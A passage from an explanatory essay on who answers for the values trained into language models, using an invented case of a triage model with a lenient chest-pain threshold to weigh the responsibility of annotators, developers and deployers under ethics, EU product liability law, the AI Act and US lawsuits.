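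Describing the outcome precisely also helps. Nobody in a training team caused "the heart attack", but one person may have decided not to measure how cautious the annotators were. Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm can be greater than the sum of the individual faults. A voting rule, a training setting and a phrase in a guideline can together turn a narrow majority among annotators into near-unanimity in a model's answers, even though whoever made each choice could reasonably have thought it minor.

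Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability. People treat software faults as inevitable "bugs", they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Treating faults as bugs is especially misleading about values. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can dismiss any mistake as part of the expected 6%. If 30 of 1,000 patients have cancer, the program could reach 94% by missing all 30 and raising 30 false alarms, or by missing none and raising 60. Some errors may be unavoidable, but how they divide between missed cancers and false alarms depends partly on the developers' preferences.

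### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. A machine that learns can change its own rules in ways its makers can't predict. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, since it could neither predict nor prevent this.

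Another of Matthias's examples shows that his argument fits values poorly. A program looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to rarely miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms, and these can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias says the programmer did the best he could and isn't responsible for the false alarms. But in a footnote he adds that the programmer "(correctly) decided" to move the errors to the less dangerous side. Somebody therefore chose how to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm, and had a reason. A wrongly diagnosed patient could ask for that reason and get an answer, even if nobody deserves blame.

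Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. That is reasonable for a single case, such as his stranded executive. But a model's caution is a statistical tendency, seen in how often it tells people at a given level of risk to go to hospital. A developer can measure that tendency before release, even without being able to predict any single reply.

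His account of instruction manuals even gives a reason to hold developers responsible. A manual, he says, passes control from the manufacturer to the user by stating what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. If a developer's documentation doesn't state how cautious its model is, the hospital that buys the model has not been given control over how cautious the model is.

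Other philosophers have divided the responsibility gap into parts or denied that it exists. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no public body that can account for it to citizens, or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent it. They class Matthias's argument as one about blame. The other gaps seem more likely in a language model's training. A doctor who grades answers without knowing what they are for can't easily recognise a duty to the eventual patients, and a developer may be unable to explain why its reward model scored one reply above another.

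Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that responsibility is flexible and includes much more than blame. Trystan Goetze (2022) accepts that computing professionals may not be to blame for what their systems do, but argues that they should take responsibility anyway because their work ties them morally to the results. Their position resembles that of the lorry driver in Bernard Williams's example, who runs over a child through no fault of his own and would seem callous if he felt no more regret than a bystander. Tigard's view works well when someone can still give reasons for a model's values, but Goetze's is more useful when nobody chose them.

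Some encoded values seem to have been chosen by no one. Nobody at Google or Meta is known to have decided that reward models built on their language models should favour "Love" or "Freedom". In such cases, no one may be to blame for the first release. But Cooper and colleagues observe that better debugging tools can turn an inevitable fault into a negligent one, and the same applies to encoded values. Now that researchers have published ways to find these leanings, developers have less excuse for not looking, and keeping a leaning they have found is a choice.

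### A caller with a different threshold

The following invented case involves most of the people who contribute to a model's advice. A developer pays a data vendor to recruit twelve emergency doctors, who grade answers about chest pain and are instructed to mark down needless alarm. The doctors happen to be relaxed about small risks, and the trained model recommends hospital only when the chance of a serious condition is above 5%. A health insurer gives the model to the nurses on its telephone line.

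A 58-year-old man phones about pain that carries a 3% risk of a heart attack. His brother died of a heart attack at home, and he would want to go to hospital for any risk above 1%. A nurse reads him the model's advice to see a doctor the next day. That night he has a heart attack, which leaves him too weak to work.

The 3% estimate was right, and the advice would have suited someone with a 5% threshold. The caller objects that it was based on other people's threshold instead of his own. Among 100 callers with his risk and his threshold, about 97 would have been fine, although the advice suited them just as badly. All 100 have the same claim to an explanation, but only the roughly three who were seriously ill could need repair. A developer that explains itself only after someone is injured will give no explanation to most of the people whose values it overrode.

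With a cautious panel, different people would complain. If the model used a 1% threshold, a woman who would have accepted a 3% risk might pay for an ambulance and lose a day's wages. Her loss would be much smaller than the man's, but many more people would suffer a similar one.

Four tests help divide responsibility in the man's case: control, knowledge, benefit and standing. A party had control if it could have changed the advice. Its knowledge includes both what it knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Benefit matters mainly in deciding who should make amends, since it is unfair to profit from a risk and leave someone else to bear the harm. A party had standing if it had any right to set the threshold for this man.

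| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Standing to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | One of twelve graders | Knows the medicine, but perhaps not the product | A fee | None |
| Data vendor | Picks and removes graders | Could test how cautious they are | Payment for the data | None |
| Guideline author | One phrase affects every grade | Knows that avoiding alarm means more missed emergencies | A salary | Only on the developer's behalf |
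| Developer | Chooses the panel, the guideline and the training, and releases the model | Can measure both kinds of error | Revenue | Can choose an openly stated default |
| Deployer (the insurer) | Can change the model's instructions or not use it | Can test it on its own members' calls | Fewer hospital bills | Can set rules that its members know about |
| Professional user (the nurse) | Can question the caller and overrule the model | Hears the caller, but may not know the threshold | Little | Should act on the caller's wishes |
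| Patient | Can ignore the advice | Knows his own values, but not the model's | Quick advice | The strongest, since the risk is his |
| Regulator | Can demand tests or disclosure | Depends on what companies report and what it tests | None directly | Can set minimum standards for everyone |

The developer owes the caller an explanation because it has the most control and could have found the threshold by testing the model. How much blame it deserves depends on whether it tested and what it did with the results. It would be negligent if it never checked, but it would have a good defence if it measured the model's caution, published the figure and told the insurer how to change it.

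The insurer has a conflict of interest, because a lenient model saves it money. If it knew about the 5% threshold and kept quiet because of the savings, it would deserve more blame than a merely careless developer. Even if it didn't know, it chose to use the model on people whose hospital bills it pays, and it should have tested in which direction the model tended to err. Because it benefits from each avoided visit, it has a strong duty to contribute to the man's care.

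The guideline's author had more influence than any of the twelve doctors. Whether she is blameworthy depends on whether she considered missed emergencies when she wrote the phrase and whether she had a chance to test it. The vendor bears little responsibility if it only recruited qualified doctors, and more if it removed the cautious ones because they slowed the work.

The nurse could have asked the caller what worried him, and perhaps she should have. But many organisations would find it convenient to blame her for everything. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, discusses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. According to the article, such people also prevent many failures by correcting the system, which then gets the credit. If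 the nurse had quietly overruled the model forty times that month, the insurer might have seen only a model that worked well.

Blaming the caller would be harsher still. He could have ignored the advice, but nobody told him it depended on a threshold. The regulator answers to the public rather than to him personally. It is at fault only if it had the power to require tests and good reason to think they were needed.

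These judgements would change if the insurer had asked every new member how cautious the threshold should be and the man had chosen 5%. He would then have accepted the risk himself. His heart attack would be just as bad, but he could no longer complain that someone else had decided for him.

### Does consulting annotators spread the responsibility?

Coyne argues that responsibility depends partly on the role annotators have. If they extend the designers' judgement, the developer keeps all the responsibility. If they provide evidence or have authority, responsibility disperses "to some degree", because the developer has a reason not to overrule them. He suggests it may be better to keep responsibility with the developer, so that somebody clearly answers for any harm.

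This is plausible for some kinds of blame. A developer that asks ten independent pharmacologists about a dose and gets the same wrong answer from all of them is less to blame than one that guessed. But the twelve emergency doctors provided no such evidence about the right level of caution, because no medical fact settles it. They could tell the developer what emergency doctors think, but the developer decided that the model should give this opinion to the caller as advice.

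The developer also chose the panel, or chose the vendor that did. Twelve more cautious doctors would have produced a different model. If a developer can predict a panel's verdict from its members, choosing the panel is almost the same as choosing the verdict. If it can't, it could still have tested the doctors on a few cases before relying on them. Either way, the developer can't claim that it merely received the threshold.

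Coyne could reply that he claims only a partial shift, and that real authority means giving up control. That reply works if the panel's decisions bind the developer. A judge isn't to blame for a jury's honest verdict, even one she disagrees with, but the court still answers for how it selected and instructed the jurors. Similarly, a developer that sets up a binding panel would still be answerable for whom it invited, which questions it let them decide and how it turned their decisions into training data. It could also share responsibility without reducing its own, just as two people who push a car off a cliff together are each fully to blame.

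Public panels carry a further danger because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, when a system goes wrong, a company can shift blame to the users who helped design it. For example, the insurer might tell the caller that patients like him had voted for the 5% threshold.

Annotators who extend the client's judgement still bear some responsibility. An annotator who clicks at random is at fault whatever her role. One who sees that a guideline would send people with obvious heart attacks to bed is not fully excused by having applied the client's judgement accurately.

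### "Our experts approved it"

A developer can also describe its annotators' role inaccurately. It might tell the public that independent doctors decided how the model should behave, after removing every doctor who disagreed with its staff. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can lead to "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility seems to pass to the annotators while the developer keeps most of it.

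He adapts the term "agency laundering" from Rubel and colleagues, who explain it with a story about a university. The head of a department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but she doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows want to abolish it, then tells the angry teachers that the committee decided. She wrongs her colleagues by preventing them from asking for her actual reasons, even if abolishing the subject was reasonable.

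Rubel and colleagues give five conditions that must all hold for agency laundering. Here the conditions are applied to a developer that answers the caller's complaint with "Our experts approved it."

| Condition | Does the developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is morally responsible for some area of activity | Yes, since it trains and releases the model |
| It gives another person or process a causal part | Yes, since the doctors' grades affect the advice |
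| It credits that person or process with morally relevant qualities | Yes, since "experts" suggests knowledge and impartiality |
| This hides the extent of its own causal part | Only if it leaves out its choice of doctors, guideline and training |
| As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened | Only if it gives no reasons of its own for the threshold |

The statement may be true and still meet all five conditions. If the caller asks why the model accepted a 3% risk on his behalf and is told that doctors approved the answer, he learns who was consulted, but not why the developer chose a panel and a guideline that led to a 5% threshold. A better answer would be, "Doctors told us which symptoms matter. We chose the threshold because more caution would have sent about 970 well people to hospital for every 30 ill ones, and we should have told you that." He might reject this reason,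 but he would know that it was the developer's.

Rubel and colleagues discuss a very similar real case, in which Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly because of scores from a private company's software. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. Even if it was, students' progress is a poor measure of teaching quality, because teachers have only a small effect on test results. A developer makes the same mistake if it uses its doctors' medical knowledge, which may be excellent, to justify a level of caution that medical knowledge can't settle.

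Consulting experts is not laundering in itself. In a variation on the university story, the head of department expects the committee to abolish the subject but appoints it because she believes in shared decisions, so she has to explain only why she set it up. Rubel and colleagues also clear a Wisconsin court of laundering, though it used a commercial program's risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis. The judge gave independent reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court ruled that such a score can't determine a sentence by itself. A developer could likewise cite its doctors and also state its own reasons.

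The conditions are less clear about intention. The head of department set out to deceive her colleagues, whereas many developers probably believe that expert approval answers the question. Rubel and colleagues' definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. They apply it to Facebook, which let advertisers target antisemitic users through automatically generated categories and said it had never intended this. Leaving out intention seems right if the aim is to protect people's ability to demand reasons, though an honest mistake deserves less blame than a deliberate deception. They also think a company can launder its agency by claiming there is a responsibility gap. A developer that says "Nobody can know why the model advised this" may be right about the individual reply, but it can still explain the threshold it trained or failed to check.

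### What developers say about themselves

Developers have accepted more responsibility in their own statements than the phrase "our experts approved it" would suggest. OpenAI's researchers said openly that InstructGPT followed their own preferences, so they could hardly have blamed their annotators for those preferences. When Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in 2022, its researchers were testing a training method, and they suggested that "a larger set of societal stakeholders" could later help decide how to create such data. Anthropic's decision therefore need not be read as a denial of responsibility.

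Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes the company as "ultimately responsible for Claude". It also says that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its own actions, despite competition and time pressure that a wiser civilisation might have avoided. Companies that build on Claude take on responsibility for ensuring it is used appropriately in their products when they accept Anthropic's policies.

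These statements are welcome, and they make it hard for Anthropic to claim later that it had no choice, but they mostly describe a role. The constitution gives reasons for many of its instructions, which is a real form of answerability, but a patient couldn't learn from it how many missed emergencies the company accepts to avoid a false alarm. The sharing of responsibility with deployers also needs more detail, because a deployer such as an insurer can take responsibility for a level of caution only if someone has told it what that level is.

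### Should annotators have professional duties?

A doctor who treats a patient has duties that an ordinary adviser doesn't have. The best argument for extending some of these duties to annotators is partly that developers pay doctors high rates for their reputation as well as their judgement. Developers tell the public about a doctor's qualifications, and patients trust the model more as a result, so she is selling a reputation that her whole profession built. She also understands better than most people in the pipeline how serious a missed heart attack is, and her grades may affect far more patients than she could treat in her career.

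On this view, an annotating doctor is like someone who writes a medical textbook. The textbook writer has no duty to examine each reader, but she has a duty to write only about what she knows, check her facts and not let someone else do the work under her name. Rubel and colleagues' idea of role responsibility supports this, since it covers the general duties of anyone who takes on a task, as well as the duties of a formal office. A doctor who has a chatbot produce her grades violates such a duty even if no patient is harmed.

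The objections to holding an annotator responsible concern her control and knowledge. Changing one vote in a hundred barely affects the finished model. A textbook's author knows who her readers are, while many annotators don't know who the client is. An annotator who fears losing her income may also feel unable to challenge a rubric. These are good reasons not to hold her responsible for the caller's heart attack, but weaker reasons to excuse a careless or dishonest grade, which is entirely within her control. Thompson's reply to "someone else would have done it" also applies to her as much as to an official.

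A reasonable professional code would therefore cover the quality of the work and leave the threshold to others. It could require annotators to stay within their field, grade honestly and report instructions they believe are dangerous. A duty to report would be unfair without a right to report, because confidentiality agreements and the threat of removal can make reporting too risky. A vendor that forbids a doctor to tell anyone about a dangerous guideline takes on much of the responsibility for her silence.

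Developers could also abuse professional duties. If medical councils began to discipline annotators, a developer might find it even easier to present the model's advice as the doctors' own. Professional codes would need to state that an annotator's signature covers her grades, not the finished model.

### Appointing someone to answer

Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to make particular people responsible for an organisation's design, so that everyone knows in advance who must notice and correct its faults. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge any individual. Its co-chairs feared that naming people would turn the report into a political fight, but he argues that without such judgements later officials have a poorer guide to what they should do differently. A developer would make the same mistake if it explained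 the caller's case by saying only that "the training process produced insufficient caution".

Applied to chest pain, Thompson's proposal would mean appointing someone to approve the model's threshold, check it after every update and explain it publicly. If the threshold changed by accident, that person would be at fault for failing to notice, even though many others had contributed to it.

According to Thompson, such an overseer has to be both independent and knowledgeable, and these requirements conflict. An employee of the developer can see the ratings and ask colleagues what went wrong, but she depends on the company for her salary. An outside doctor can criticise the company freely but may see only what it chooses to show her. The conflict would be reduced if the overseer had a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short and a right to inspect the ratings, the guidelines and both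 error rates. She would still need help from the people whose work she was checking.

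## What the law and disclosure rules require

A developer that appointed such an overseer would do so by choice. The caller who had a heart attack after his insurer's nurse told him to wait has to persuade a court to award him compensation. European product law now covers AI models, but it compensates only some of the harm that a model's values can cause.

### Software as a product in the European Union

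The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

The directive applies to products released in the EU after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither law. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, although an update that substantially changes a model can bring it under the new ones.

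The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it excludes the content of e-books and media files. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the 1985 law in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper's health column had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the mistake was in its content.

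A developer could argue that "see a doctor tomorrow" is also just information. The caller could reply that a newspaper prints the same sentence for everybody, whereas the model produced this advice by running on his details. According to the directive's preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". The directive doesn't settle the point, but the caller's argument seems stronger, because a developer can test a model's threshold and change it in an update, much as an engineer adjusts a brake.

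### Could a contestable default be a defect?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that a person "is entitled to expect". Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and what its intended users need. According to the preamble, the standard is what the public at large, rather than any particular person, may expect.

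That weakens the caller's objection that the model used other people's threshold instead of his. If a court decides that the public may expect any threshold between 1% and 5%, a model that uses 5% is legally safe enough, even if the caller wanted 1%.

He would have a better case if the developer had advertised the model as cautious. He could also compare the model to a smoke alarm. A product meant to prevent damage can be defective if it fails to do so, and a medical advice line is meant partly to catch emergencies. But a smoke alarm that never missed a fire would probably give many false alarms, so the court would still have to decide how many missed emergencies are too many.

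A contestable default can therefore be a defect, but only if a court thinks it falls outside what the public is entitled to expect. "Entitled" covers both what people do expect and what they ought to be able to expect. If the developer never stated its threshold, a judge may be the first person to assess it openly, after somebody has been hurt. A disclaimer wouldn't prevent this, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe and a contract can't exclude the manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

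The directive also limits liability to cases of death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability by themselves, though people may be able to claim for them under other laws.

These limits give a developer that wants to minimise compensation a reason to lower the model's threshold, whatever its users would prefer. A threshold of 5% rather than 1% leaves more people with serious illnesses at home, and those whom the delay injures may have a claim. The lower threshold sends more well people to hospital, but those who lose only a day's wages or the price of an ambulance have no claim under the directive.

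Many of the values that worry critics cause none of the listed kinds of injury. A model's individualist career advice to a Nigerian wife, or its slanted account of rent control, will rarely give anyone a product liability claim.

### Which of the people involved would pay

The European Union's directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts their own name on it. The model's developer qualifies, and so would the insurer if it offered the model to its members under its own brand. If the developer is based outside the EU, the caller can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

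An insurer that only writes a system prompt is less clearly a manufacturer. It becomes one if it substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also adds to the danger. Raising the threshold from 1% to 5% might qualify if the developer had never considered such a change, but probably wouldn't if the developer had offered the threshold as a setting.

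The manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, and a component can be intangible. It is unclear whether doctors' ratings count as one, because the finished model contains parameters that the ratings helped to adjust, not the ratings themselves. Even if they do count, a component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the final product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A data vendor whose doctors followed the developer's guideline in marking down "needless alarm" could rely on this defence. So could a doctor if a court treated her as the manufacturer of her own ratings, though that is unlikely.

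If the developer and the insurer are both liable, the caller can recover the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The nurse's mistakes don't reduce what the developer owes the caller, although the caller's own carelessness might. The directive doesn't apply to services as such, so a claim about the nurse's own advice would depend on national negligence law.

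### Proving what the training did

The caller has to prove that the model was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but he has never seen the guideline, the ratings or the developer's tests. If he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the caller shows that it is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the model works internally. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

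A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. The developer's own knowledge isn't the standard, so a developer that never counted missed emergencies can't rely on its ignorance if counting them was possible.

These rules make it easier to establish how the model behaves and why. They can't establish which threshold the public is entitled to expect.

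### Twenty-seven national versions

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before that deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress.

Germany has since passed its act, which also lets courts order evidence from third parties such as suppliers (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), so a court could ask a data vendor for its grading guideline. The vendor could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal wouldn't create a presumption that the model is defective. Under a separate procedure, an independent expert can examine secret material such as training data without the other side seeing it, at least at first.

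Austria was much further behind. Five days before the deadline, its parliament had no government bill, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post on an Austrian small-business blog. When a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

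National laws will also differ in content. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption about complex cases, and it is unclear whether that wording is compatible with the directive. Two people harmed in the same way by the same model could therefore get different results in Helsinki and Berlin.

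The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. It could have helped with harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination in hiring. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. But members of the European Parliament are split, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

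Britain is considering a change similar to the new product rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### What the AI Act asks about annotation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its strictest data rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort emergency patients by urgency. A model sold for the insurer's telephone line could be in this category. A general chatbot might not be, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain, because the category depends largely on a system's intended purpose.

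Article 10 of the act requires the provider of a high-risk system to properly manage steps such as annotation and labelling. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure and check the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Its technical file must describe the labelling procedures and what the system is designed to optimise.

These duties would reveal useful facts, but they fit factual labels better than value judgements. The data must be as free of errors as possible, which makes sense for a label such as "this heart tracing is abnormal", but "needlessly alarming" has no agreed correct answer to check against. The data must also be sufficiently representative, with particular attention to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A dataset could describe callers of every age and background and still contain the judgements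 of twelve like-minded doctors.

These rules don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the content they used for training. For models released before then, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

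A voluntary code of practice provides a documentation form that covers the main design choices in training and how the developer obtained its data, including its annotation methods and resources. A regulator could learn a good deal from a full answer, but the form is not public. The public summary mainly lists the data's sources, such as public datasets, licensed collections and the largest websites the developer copied. It was meant partly to help copyright holders, and its template doesn't require the developer to describe its annotators or publish their instructions.

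The same code comes closer to Thompson's proposal in its rules on the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, computing power and information. But this commitment concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that treats chest pain a little too lightly.

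### American lawsuits over trained behaviour

The United States has neutrality rules for the models that federal agencies buy, but otherwise mostly leaves such questions to the states and their courts. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim that OpenAI made GPT-4o defective by designing it to encourage emotional dependence, and that it failed to warn of the danger.

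The Raines treat the wording of OpenAI's guidance to its models as a design choice. They allege that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in 2024 told them instead not to end such conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed that month. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether the behaviour the Raines describe was a design defect.

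If the case reaches that question, California law offers two tests. Under one, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test would require OpenAI to justify how it weighed a conversation that comforts a lonely user against one that keeps him from getting help. That is close to answerability, although only someone with an injury claim can demand it this way.

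An earlier case went slightly further. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested this distinction.

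The distinction resembles the one the EU draws between software and information. A model's values don't fit neatly into either category, because a developer trains a level of caution into the model as part of its design, but users encounter that caution only in the sentences the model writes.

### A doctor who treats and a doctor who grades

Some states have instead restricted what a chatbot may claim to be or do. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada prohibits AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Since January 2026, California has banned AI products from using titles or phrases that imply their advice comes from a licensed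 health professional.

These laws clarify who is responsible for treatment but provide little guidance on which values the advice should reflect. In Illinois, a therapist who approves a plan is responsible for it whether she is cautious or relaxed. The state's law also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that comforts users is hard to classify.

A doctor who treats patients can lose her licence if she is dangerously careless. Her patients can sue her for negligence, and her insurance will usually pay if they win. She also keeps notes under her own name, so a patient who suffers harm knows whom to ask about it.

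A doctor who grades answers for a vendor may hold the same licence as one who treats patients, but she and the patient don't know each other's names. Negligence law usually requires some relationship between doctor and patient before the doctor owes a duty of care, though courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient he had never met. According to the nurse practitioner, he said the patient didn't need to come in. The patient died of sepsis three days later. Minnesota's supreme court ruled that the doctor could owe her a duty because he could foresee that she would rely on his decision.

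A court would have to extend that reasoning a long way to apply it to an annotator. The hospital doctor was deciding about one woman, whereas an annotator's grade is one of thousands and concerns an invented patient. The annotator's malpractice insurance is unlikely to cover the work if it applies only to treating patients. The company can therefore advertise her medical standing while she carries few of the duties that normally come with it. It would be unfair to make her liable for the finished model, but the law could require whoever advertises her expertise to carry the insurance.

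### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on how much they publish. In the first edition, in 2023, ten developers earned on average about 17% of the available points for disclosing how they used human labour. The questions covered workers' locations, their pay and the instructions they received.

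The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025 by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored 13 developers. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index again included questions about human-made data and the instructions behind it, and training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

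The index measures whether developers publish information, not whether their choices are good. A developer could earn credit for publishing its guideline even if the guideline told doctors to ignore mild chest pain. Publishing it would still be an improvement, because outsiders could then object.

### What better documentation would reveal

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets. In 2022, Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed CrowdWorkSheets, which deal specifically with annotation. Each form would reveal something different about the twelve emergency doctors who graded answers about chest pain.

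| Form | What the developer would describe | What readers might learn about the twelve doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, first language, social background and training | They are similar in age and background, and all work in emergency medicine |
| Datasheet | Who created and paid for the data, how workers were recruited and paid, and how the data were cleaned and labelled | A vendor recruited them for a developer, which kept only the majority's verdicts |
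| CrowdWorkSheet | Which parts of the task are subjective, whose perspectives matter, how the instructions came about, and how individual answers became final labels | The guideline penalised "needless alarm", and four of the twelve often disagreed with the result |

The CrowdWorkSheet would help the caller most, because it would require the developer to state that caution is a subjective part of the task. The data statement would help less than it seems to, because doctors' backgrounds are a poor predictor of how they grade. In such a small group, a detailed profile could also identify individual doctors.

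None of the three forms would include the model's threshold, so the developer would still have to test the finished model and publish both error rates.

Even complete documentation wouldn't determine who is accountable. If the developer published the 5% threshold and the insurer used the model anyway, the developer could cite the document as evidence that the insurer knew about the threshold, and the insurer could cite it as evidence that the developer chose it.

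Documentation has more force when a law gives it consequences. Under the EU's product rules, the caller could use a published guideline as evidence of how the developer designed and presented the model. Without such a law, he could write to the dataset's maintainers, using the contact details in its datasheet, and ask why the model accepted a 3% risk on his behalf, but the datasheet doesn't oblige them to reply.
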